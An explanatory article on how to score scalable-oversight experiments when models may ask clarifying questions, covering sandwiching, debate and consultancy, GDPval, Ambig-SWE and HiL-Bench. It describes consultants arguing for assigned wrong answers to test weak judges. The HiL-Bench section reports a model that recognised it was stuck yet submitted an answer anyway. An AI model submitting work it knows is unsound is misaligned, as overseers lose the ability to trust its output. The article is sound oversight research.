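# Scoring oversight experiments in which the model may ask clarifying questions

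## What an oversight experiment measures, and what changes when the model can ask

An oversight experiment tests whether people can get good work out of an AI system and can tell whether the work is good. The people may set the task or only mark the result, and in cheaper versions a weaker language model stands in for them. The research field behind these experiments, scalable oversight, starts from the problem that people steer language models largely by rating their outputs, and a rating is of little use when the rater cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one.

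Scalable oversight has two common definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016), as restated in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A clarifying question bears on both the scarce time in the first definition and the missing skill in the second, because it uses the overseer's time and asks about something the overseer knows better than the model does, namely what he or she wants. The evidence on oversight protocols comes almost entirely from experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented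 case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

### Sandwiching

In 2022 no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers had none to practise on. Bowman and colleagues worked from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model already does better than an ordinary person but worse than a specialist.

The non-experts understand what the task is for and want it done well, but lack the knowledge to do or check it without help. The model has most of the knowledge but cannot be trusted to use it properly. The experts can do the task and check it, but they stay out of the experiment until the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. They work with the model until the group is satisfied, and clinicians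 then assess the outcome. This assessment shows whether the group's confidence was justified, a check nobody will have once a system outperforms the clinicians too.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of this. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer labels replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter chat model and then a different 100 without it.

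| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best solo result on both tasks. The model dates from 2022, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the caveats apply to any experiment of this type. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided and could hardly be called non-experts. They note that excluding them makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help does no good. Participants also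 saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. Their confidence rose along with their accuracy, but it was sometimes too high. When the pooled vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Throughout, participants questioned the model, exchanging about eleven turns with it over an exam question and about six over a story. They learned to ask about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and to clear the conversation in between to reveal inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up. The model had no need to ask anything back. Bowman and colleagues list as one limit of their experiment that the multiple-choice questions were unambiguous, so everybody knew what a correct answer would look like, even if they didn't know which option was correct.

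### Who questions whom

In consultancy, a baseline for experiments on debate between models, the judge also asks the questions. A single consultant argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, often a wrong one, and a weaker judge questions the consultant before deciding whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced the baseline. Its human judges were 74% accurate with a human consultant and 84% accurate with two human debaters. With AI speakers, they were 80% accurate in consultancy and 78% accurate in debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses three rounds. In the first, the consultant makes its case and the judge raises questions. The consultant answers them in the second and presents its final evidence in the third.

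It is unclear how much the judge's questions help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with the model Qwen3.5-122B. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) build a formal protocol in which a human questions a model about a claim. A request to clarify can guide the human towards the next check, but only a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim counts as evidence for accepting it.

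In the 2025 and 2026 experiments on clarifying questions, the model instead asks the person who set the task, before or during the work, about what that person wants. Cross-examining the model cannot supply this information, because the model does not have it. One of these studies, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), is a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts answer questions before the work begins.

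When the model can ask questions, we need to distinguish the task giver, who sets the task and answers questions about it, from the judge, who decides whether the finished work is correct. In the 2022 experiment, an answer key determined whether the work was correct, and nobody had to answer questions about the task. One person can fill both roles, but large evaluations usually assign them to different people. A judge who never saw the model's questions or the replies may then mark the work against a different idea of the task than the task giver's.

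### One prompt, one deliverable

Evaluations of models on professional work usually don't let the model ask questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. For each one they wrote a request, often with reference files, and supplied the finished product. The model receives the request and files once and returns one deliverable, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Another professional from the same occupation then ranks the model's deliverable against the human one without being told which is which.

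On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, the researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three graders compare each sample, giving nine comparisons per task and model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the professional's or better. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, a December review that covers GPT-5.2, discusses a later win rate of 70.9%.

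In GDPval the task giver is the professional who wrote the request, and the judge is a stranger from the same trade. This can work only if the request contains everything that matters. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the tasks as "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive", and add that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write. Making the requests precise took an average of five human reviews per task, and graders still rated about 8% of the tasks as underspecified, meaning that the instructions left out something needed to do the work as the task giver wanted.

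Patwardhan and colleagues did test shortened requests, which were on average 42% as long as the originals, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process). The shorter requests left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and what format the deliverable should have. GPT-5 did worse with the expert graders on these requests, which the researchers attributed to its difficulty in working out the context. They ran the test on an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates cannot be compared with the main results.

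The short request omitted two kinds of information. A model can find the location of some data by searching the files, so missing it shows a lack of diligence. But if nobody wrote the client's preferred format in the files, the model can only guess or ask, and GPT-5 could not ask. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether the graders worked from the long request or the short one. A grader with the long request would penalise the model for missing a format it had no way of knowing, while a grader with the short one might not notice that anything was missing.

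### One small task in three conditions

Suppose a shop owner gives a model a spreadsheet of the orders for March and asks for the average order value. It lists 100 orders worth £5,000 in total, an average of £50. Customers returned ten of these orders, worth £1,400, for a refund. The owner wants the refunded orders left out, but the request does not mention refunds. Leaving them out gives 90 orders worth £3,600, an average of £40. The experimenter, who knows what the owner wants, writes £40 into the scoring key, the standard against which the judge marks the answer.

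In the full-information condition, the model receives the complete request, including the instruction to leave out refunds. A wrong answer here is a failure of competence, such as making an arithmetic error or using the wrong column.

In the no-question condition, the model receives only the request and has to choose an interpretation. It may answer £50 with correct arithmetic and be marked wrong. It may also leave out the refunds without being told to, perhaps because analysts commonly do, and get the expected answer of £40. The score therefore depends partly on skill and partly on whether the model's default habits happen to match the answer key.

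In the question condition, the model receives the bare request and may ask questions. If it asks whether refunded orders count, the owner says no and the model answers £40. But the model may not ask a useful question. It might ask whether she wants the figure in pounds, which takes her just as long to answer and doesn't settle whether refunds count, or it might ask nothing and guess as before. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) applies these three conditions to software repairs, with a language model playing the task giver. Recovery is the share of the gap between the no-question and full-information scores that asking closes.

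Judged correctness is the first thing to compare across the three conditions and the easiest to measure. But it depends on a particular judge using a particular answer key, and £50 is wrong only because of something the owner had in mind.

Overseer workload, the time and effort people spend answering questions and checking the result, also matters. In the question condition, the owner spends a minute on a reply. In the no-question condition, she spends no time until the answer arrives, but then she has to notice that it includes the refunds. She may well miss them, because £50 is a plausible average. Full information also takes work, because somebody has to think of the refunds in advance and write the instruction down.

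GDPval offers a way to put numbers on this. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a job takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews the deliverable, and does the whole job by hand if the deliverable falls short:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time the professional needs without the model, and w the model's win rate against the professional. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and took only a few minutes per task, so the total time, M + R + (1 − w)H, was about 360 minutes, or 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the model can ask questions and the task giver spends Q minutes answering them, Q is added to the total, and w rises if the answers help. Each percentage point of win rate saves about four minutes, so ten minutes of answering breaks even if it raises the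 win rate by about two and a half points.

That sum is only an extension of the paper's formula, and it assumes that review time stays at 109 minutes, which answering questions could well change. An owner who has just explained about the refunds knows what to look for and may check faster, or she may assume the model has understood her and check less. The formula also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, and a misread task that gets through review can be such a mistake.

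Disputes over meaning are harder to count. Suppose the owner passes the marking to her accountant, who sees only the bare request. The accountant accepts £50 and the owner rejects it. Neither has made an error, because they disagree about what the task was. Ordinary measures of agreement between judges do not isolate this kind of disagreement. Graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement, but that figure does not separate differences in taste from different readings of the request.

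A recorded question and answer can settle the accountant's case if the accountant sees the record. It can also create a new dispute. If the owner is busy when the model asks and tells it to leave the refunds in, the model will return £50 as she instructed, but that answer will be scored as wrong against a key written the week before.

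## Ambig-SWE: one coding task with full, missing and recoverable information

Software repair suits the three-condition design because a test suite can mark the code by the same standard before and after a round of questions, whereas a human judge might become more lenient. *Ambig-SWE*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, grew out of *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from twelve Python projects. Each issue comes with the project's code from that time and hidden tests that a correct repair must pass. Human reviewers had already removed the issues that were too vague to solve, so the original text can serve as the complete request.

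### Removing the details, and giving them to a simulated user

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a short summary. Their prompt asked for a text that would let a coding agent understand the general problem but not solve it. On average, the summaries kept 18% of the words in the original issue and 8.5% of its named items. One summary mentions an unnamed method that fails on byte input in Python 3, while a similar method handles both text and bytes.

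Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that some real issues contain just as little detail. One issue for the mathematics library SymPy consists only of a request for ASCII printing of singularity functions. But people tend to leave out what they take for granted, whereas GPT-4o had instructions to leave out whatever would help most with the repair. The gap between the short and the complete request is therefore probably wider than in ordinary use.

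A second GPT-4o instance plays the task giver. This simulated user has the complete issue, the developers' discussion of it (which the dataset calls hints), and a list of the files that need changing. It is told to stay in character, to share information when a question bears directly on it, and otherwise to reply that it doesn't have that information.

In the full-information condition, the agent gets the complete issue and the hints and cannot ask questions. In the no-question condition, it gets only the summary. The question condition adds a notice that the user is holding back useful details and an instruction to ask for them in at most three exchanges. The agents work in OpenHands, open-source software that lets a model read files, edit code and run commands.

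In the question condition, the prompt required models to ask questions, because they hardly ever did so unless pushed. Qwen 3 Coder, an open-weight model, ignored this instruction, so the researchers gave it a separate opening phase in which it could write only questions. The solve rates below therefore measure how well models use answers when required to ask. A separate experiment tests whether they ask on their own.

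### Solve rates and recovery

The solve rates in the three conditions give each model's recovery:

recovery = (question score − no-question score) / (full-information score − no-question score)

Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 24.2% of the issues from the summary alone, 39.6% when it asked questions, and 49.4% from the complete issue. Its recovery was (39.6 − 24.2) / (49.4 − 24.2) = 15.4 / 25.2, or 61%. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 solved far fewer issues but had almost the same recovery, 11.4 / 18.4, or 62%.

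| Model | No-question | Question | Full-information | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 24.2% | 39.6% | 49.4% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 15.4% | 26.8% | 33.8% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 6% | about 7% | about 12% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 3% | about 5% | about 9% | 29% |

Some of these scores are reconstructed from the published significance tests. On pass-or-fail results, a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test depends only on how many issues change from fail to pass between conditions and how many change from pass to fail. For Sonnet 3.5, Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a p-value of 8.55 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the change from no questions to questions. A gain of 77 issues with no losses gives exactly that value, and 77 out of 500 is 15.4 percentage points. The same method gives Haiku a gain of 57 issues, which agrees with the 74% improvement stated in the paper's text.

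These p-values fit only if the agent never failed an issue that it had solved before, but an agent that reworks 500 issues will nearly always fail a few of those. The tests seem to have compared totals rather than results issue by issue. If so, the gains are less certain than the p-values suggest.

Ambig-SWE instead reports the score with asking as a share of the full-information score, which is about 80% for both Claude models, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama. This overstates the benefit of asking, because it includes what a model achieves without asking. Sonnet 3.5 reaches 49% of its full-information score from the summary alone, and DeepSeek-V2 about 46%. Recovery subtracts this starting score, but it becomes unstable when the gap between the summary-only and full-information scores is small. DeepSeek-V2's 24% recovery represents only eight extra issues out of a gap of 33.

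The published figures for newer models conflict. In the enlarged version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 reaches 89% of its full-information score when it can ask questions, and a breakdown by type of answer implies that it scores about 62% in that setting. Its full-information score would then be about 70%, in line with the 70.4% that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists for Sonnet 4 with OpenHands on the complete issues. But elsewhere in the same paper, Sonnet 4's score when it can ask questions is 41.8%, and the significance tests fit this lower figure. Their p-value for the difference between that setting and full information, 9.0 × 10⁻²⁹, requires a gap of more than 20 points, and a score of 62% would give a gap of only about eight.

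The lower figure probably comes from an earlier round of runs. If it were right, asking would have helped Sonnet 4 very little, since the gain over the no-question condition was barely significant (p = 0.03). If 62% is right, asking may have closed most of the gap. We therefore can't calculate Sonnet 4's recovery from the published numbers with any confidence.

### Noticing that something is missing

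Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models ask when they should by giving each agent either the complete issue or the summary and making questions optional. Three prompts encouraged questions to different degrees, from merely allowing them to telling the agent that its success depended on having all the details. An agent was right if it asked when given the summary or went ahead when given the complete issue, so an agent that never asks scores 50%.

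| Model | Best prompt | Accuracy | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | strongest | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | middle | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | mildest | 69% | 30% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | strongest | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strongest | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | any | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The table slightly overstates how well the models do, because it shows each one's results under the prompt that suited it best. Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of the summaries under the mildest prompt. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly, and Llama asked about nearly everything. Ambig-SWE concludes that prompting can change how often a model asks but does not reliably teach it when to ask.

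Even Sonnet 4's 89% may be a poor guide to how it would handle real requests. The summaries are short and abstract and the originals are long and full of code, so an agent could do well just by asking whenever the text is brief. Such an agent would ask needless questions about a short but sufficient request and fail to ask about a long one that omits a crucial detail. The solve rates also don't penalize needless questions, which other benchmarks have since tried to do.

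### Scoring the questions

The researchers scored the questions in two ways by how much the agent learned from them. The first score uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how much the agent's information after the exchange differs from its initial summary. For the second, GPT-4o rated the user's answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how new they were.

Qwen 3 Coder learned the most on the first score (0.179), but it asked 6.0 questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 came close (0.171) with 4.0 questions. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there, while Qwen and DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about details in the code. Llama asked 2.6 questions, many of them vague, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned the least. GPT-4o's ratings separated the models less well, with all the capable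 ones rated near 4.

Models that learned more did not necessarily solve more issues. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Part of the gap must be because Sonnet is better at programming. But the learning scores also give equal weight to everything new in an answer, as the researchers acknowledge, so a useless detail about the user's operating system can count as much as the behaviour the user wants. A question that gets the user to reveal the fix would also score very well.

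### Answers that help with the solution

The simulated user can reveal part of the repair. According to one task's summary, InheritDocstrings, which copies documentation from a parent class to its subclasses, fails to handle properties. Haiku 3.5 asked where the code was, and the user named the file, astropy/utils/misc.py. DeepSeek-V2 asked how the code currently worked, and the user replied that it relied on inspect.isfunction, which fails for properties. This second reply goes beyond stating what the user wants and diagnoses the bug, so the agent only has to write the repair. It is as if the shop owner from the spreadsheet example were asked whether refunds count and also sent a list of the rows to delete.

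The question score therefore mixes the value of learning what the task giver wants with the value of getting help with the task. This may not matter for an ordinary user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues deliberately gave the simulated user the file list, reasoning that people often know more than they write down. File names are also useful in every task, which makes it easy to track which models ask for them. But the mixture matters a great deal in an oversight experiment, because the non-experts in a sandwiching study couldn't have told DeepSeek-V2 which function was at fault.

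The researchers did analyse one type of help separately, splitting the question runs by whether the agent had obtained the names of the files to change.

| Model | Runs in which it got file names | Solve rate with them | Solve rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 59.5% | 37.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 36.9% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 6.3% | 4.3% |

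These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the file names contributed. If the runs with file names had gone no better than the runs without them, Sonnet 3.5 would have lost about 1.9 points of its 15.4-point gain from asking, and Haiku about 3.0 of its 11.4. DeepSeek-V2 would have lost 2.6 points, more than its entire gain of 1.6. So file names explain little of Sonnet's gain and possibly all of DeepSeek-V2's.

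The estimate is rough because the agents chose when to ask for a location, and they may have asked on issues that were easier for other reasons. Sonnet's 59.5% also comes from only about 40 runs. Qwen 3 Coder, by contrast, solved fewer issues when it had the file names. The split also ignores the other leak, so a run in which the user explained the cause of the bug but named no file counts as a run without help.

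File names also distort the full-information score in the recovery formula. An agent in the full-information condition receives the issue and the hints but not the file list. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) found that 35.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified do not name the faulty files or functions. In those tasks, the simulated user may know which files are faulty, while the full-information agent has to find them itself unless the hints name them. The full-information score is then not a true ceiling, and recovery could exceed 100% even if the agent that asks questions understands the user's request no better.

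### Runs that would separate the two

One remedy is to restrict what the simulated user can reveal. For each issue, the experimenter lists the facts missing from the summary and removes any about the bug's cause or location. The user may then reveal a remaining fact only when asked for it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues already have a prompt that produces a numbered list of missing facts, which would be a starting point.

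*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous programming problems, has a simulated user of roughly this type. A fixed rule decides whether a question asks about the missing item, and its decisions matched a language model's in 193 of 200 cases. Such a rule is harder to write for real software. If the agent asks which method fails on byte input, the answer, Header.fromstring, completes the request but also tells the agent where to look. Somebody has to decide whether the method name counts as part of the request or part of the solution, and for some issues neither choice will be clearly right.

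Another remedy is to give a fresh agent, which cannot ask questions, both the summary and the replies that an agent received in the question condition. If the fresh agent does as well as the first, asking helped only by supplying the answers. If it does worse, asking at the right moment or with the code in view also helped. The fresh agent might instead do better, because questions use up turns and the older models had only 30 per task.

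The same method can show why two models score differently. Giving Haiku the answers Sonnet received, and Sonnet the answers Haiku received, would show whether Sonnet's higher score comes from its questions or its programming.

Two cheaper runs without a simulated user would control for the file list. An agent given the summary and the file names, but no other answers, would show how much the file locations help without clarification. An agent given the complete issue and the file names would provide a proper ceiling for the recovery formula.

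None of this shows which missing requirements matter most. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks, and uses the results to design the training of a model that asks clarifying questions. The paper allows a single round of questions.

### One agent to notice gaps, another to write the code

In Ambig-SWE, the same agent has to explore the code, repair it and notice when it lacks information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) splits these jobs between a main agent, which explores the project and edits the code, and an intent agent, which follows the record of the work and looks for missing information. On shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, using OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%.

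*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an online summary of the revised paper, reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of tasks with missing information and no questions, and 70.4% with full information. The two-agent system therefore recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 points lost to missing information, or 94%, and the single agent recovered 6.4, or 41%. Both used the same model and lacked the same information, so the difference lies in how each system decides what to ask and when. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, when it may already have committed to a wrong reading, while the pair asked most of theirs in the early and middle stages.

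The 54.8% means that Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half of the issues from the shortened text. An agent can often reproduce a bug and work out the rest from the code. It may also remember the project, since the issues and their fixes are public. Self-contained problems give it much less information to work from. On ClarEval's problems, ambiguous wording cut the first-attempt success rate from 89% to 9%, according to the same summary.

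The pair could reach a recovery of 94% by asking nearly perfect questions, or by asking moderately good ones of a user who helps with the solution, and the four scores aren't enough to determine which happened. The second agent may also improve the work for reasons unrelated to questions, for instance by giving the record a fresh review. Running the pair on the complete issues would test this. If it scored above 70.4% there, the ceiling in the recovery formula would be too low for the pair.

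The pair's choice of when to ask looks sensible, because it asked on the tasks where the short request lowered the solve rate most. It asked on 68.8% of the tasks. On the rest it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% that Sonnet 4.5 solved when it could not ask. These figures imply that on the tasks where the pair did ask, Sonnet 4.5 without questions solved only about 44%, while the pair solved 66%.

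A later and less favourable study, *CONTRA* (2026), finds that the method from *Ask or Assume?* often misses necessary questions, as does simply prompting a model to ask. It tests clarification methods on a different benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench, with agents built on GPT-5.5 and three other models and a limit of five questions. *CONTRA* presents a competing method, which did better with all four agents. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a missed question does not lower the solve rate if the agent guesses right or the tests never check the point.

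The solve rate also leaves out how much work the questions cause for the user, who is simulated here and answers all of them. The revised *Ask or Assume?* extends the experiment to open-weight models, and its two-agent system solved 69.4% of tasks with Kimi K2.6, the same share as with Sonnet 4.5. But Kimi asked questions on 87% of the tasks, with 8.7 questions each time on average, against 3.1 for Sonnet. Over all tasks, the user gave about 7.6 answers per task with Kimi and 2.1 with Sonnet.

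## HiL-Bench: scoring both missed and needless questions

An experimenter who wants to penalise needless questions must first decide which questions a task requires. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by deliberately putting gaps in the tasks and keeping a register of them. The benchmark, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, has 300 tasks. Half are changes to real software projects, taken from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half are database questions from BIRD that the model must answer by writing an SQL query. The researchers avoided SWE-bench Verified, the source of Ambig-SWE's tasks, because leading models had memorised many of its problems.

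### The register and the answering tool

Each task contains three to five gaps, and the whole set contains 1,131. In 42% of them, a required value is missing. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

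Trained annotators wrote the gaps, and other people checked each task in five or six rounds. A gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have exactly one answer, which the model could neither find in the files nor guess. This ruled out gaps with a conventional answer, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer would guess those.

For each gap, the register holds a description, the exact answer and several ways a model might phrase the question. When the tested model asks a question, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares it with the register. If the question targets a registered gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns the words "irrelevant question". Ambig-SWE's simulated user could explain the cause of a bug, but this tool can give only the stored answers. Those answers also agree with the scoring key, so a model cannot lose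 marks for following them, as it could when the busy shop owner forgot what she had written the week before.

Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found just over 60% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the request and the answering tool. A model that must ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

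A task had to pass two checks to enter the benchmark. The reference models could solve it at most 5% of the time without the answering tool, and at least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers at the start. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives the second threshold as 85%.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with two ratios. Precision is the share of the model's questions that target a registered gap. Recall is the share of the registered gaps that the model's questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

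Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't make up for poor precision with high recall. In the paper's example, a task has five gaps and the model finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, about 14.5%. A model that found the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%.

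If no two questions target the same gap, the formula reduces to 2R / (Q + B), where R is the number of gaps found, Q the number of questions and B the number of gaps in the task. One more question then raises the expected score if its chance of finding a new gap is more than half the current Ask-F1. The model that has asked 50 questions needs a chance above 7%, while the model that has asked four needs one above 44%. The penalty for a needless question therefore shrinks as Ask-F1 falls, so a model that has already wasted much of the task giver's time loses very little by asking more needless questions.

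### Results by model

All the models used the same agent software, and according to Scale AI, the prompt told them a knowledgeable person was available to answer questions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three independent runs is correct. By the paper's headline figures, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks with full information and 38% when it had to ask. The paper has appeared with two slightly different results tables. The figures below come from the more consistent one, in the copy Elfeki and colleagues posted on Scale AI's site.

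| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Software, full information | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The no-question scores are near zero by design, so recovery is roughly the second figure in each pair divided by the first. For Opus 4.6, it is about 43% on database tasks and 14% on software tasks. Three of the four models solved only 67% to 69% of the software tasks when given every answer, so they would have failed about a third of those tasks however well they asked.

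Elfeki and colleagues attribute the rest of the drop to poor judgement about when to ask. The number of gaps per task also matters a lot, because the model has to resolve all of them to pass. If a model finds each gap with a probability of 61%, as Opus 4.6 did on the database tasks, and its successes are independent, it finds all four gaps of a typical task in about 14% of runs. At least one of three runs then finds them all about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% that Opus 4.6 achieved. With one gap per task, the same skill at asking would give about 94%, so the benchmark might have shown hardly any of the fall from 91% to 39%.

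The paper's appendix covers ten models and combines the two kinds of task. Elfeki and colleagues give the number of questions per task for four of the models. The number for the other six can be calculated from precision and recall, and the same calculation reproduces the published numbers for the first four.

| Model | Solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
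| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% | 4.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% | 1.1 |
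| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% | 1.2 |

An ideal model would ask about 3.8 questions per task, one for each gap. GPT-5.5 asked that many, but only about half of them addressed a gap. Kimi K2.6 had the best precision but missed most of the gaps because it asked fewer than two questions per task.

Models with similar solve rates can have very different Ask-F1 scores. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved about a fifth of the tasks, but their Ask-F1 scores differ by 13 points. Scale AI's explanation is that GLM asked fewer questions and made better use of the answers. However, the published precision and recall imply that GLM asked more questions, about seven per task against Gemini's 4.6. Someone assigning tasks would get as many correct results from either model but would spend considerably more time answering GLM's questions, which Ask-F1 reflects and the solve rate does not.

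Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models seldom noticed that information was missing and instead built solutions on wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions on the database tasks, but many were too broad to count.

The HiL-Bench paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its alignment failures (cases where a model pursues the wrong goal or invents information). That figure comes from only 20 runs, all in the no-question condition, where Claude had nobody to ask. In the question condition, the figure was 40%, also of 20 runs. The behaviour therefore persisted when help was available, but the evidence for this is about eight runs.

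The paper concludes that poor asking is a property of the models themselves. A follow-up, Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, weakens this conclusion. It compares agents in their own commercial software, where tuning the agent's skills (reusable written instructions) raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. A HiL-Bench score thus describes a model together with its software and instructions, and changing the instructions can matter more than changing the model.

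### How the scores were averaged

The two results tables differ in a way that affects any comparison of Ask-F1 scores. In the version with the 91% and 38%, the software Ask-F1 scores do not match the reported precision and recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a precision of 56.6% and a recall of 38.2%, which give an Ask-F1 of 45.6%, but the table reports 41.6%. The scores reported for the other three models are also too low, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. The database scores in the same table do match.

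The likely cause is that the researchers calculated Ask-F1 for each software task and then averaged the results. An average of harmonic means can never exceed the harmonic mean of the averages, and all four software scores are lower than that. The paper states only that it aggregates the scores by domain.

In the other version, every row follows from its own precision and recall. The ten-model table agrees with that version, and its combined columns fit pooling all questions and all gaps across the two domains. For example, Gemini's precision was 47.5% on software and 35.6% on databases. Its combined precision is 39%, which matches an average weighted by the number of questions it asked in each domain (2.7 per software task and 6.6 per database task). An unweighted average would be about 42%.

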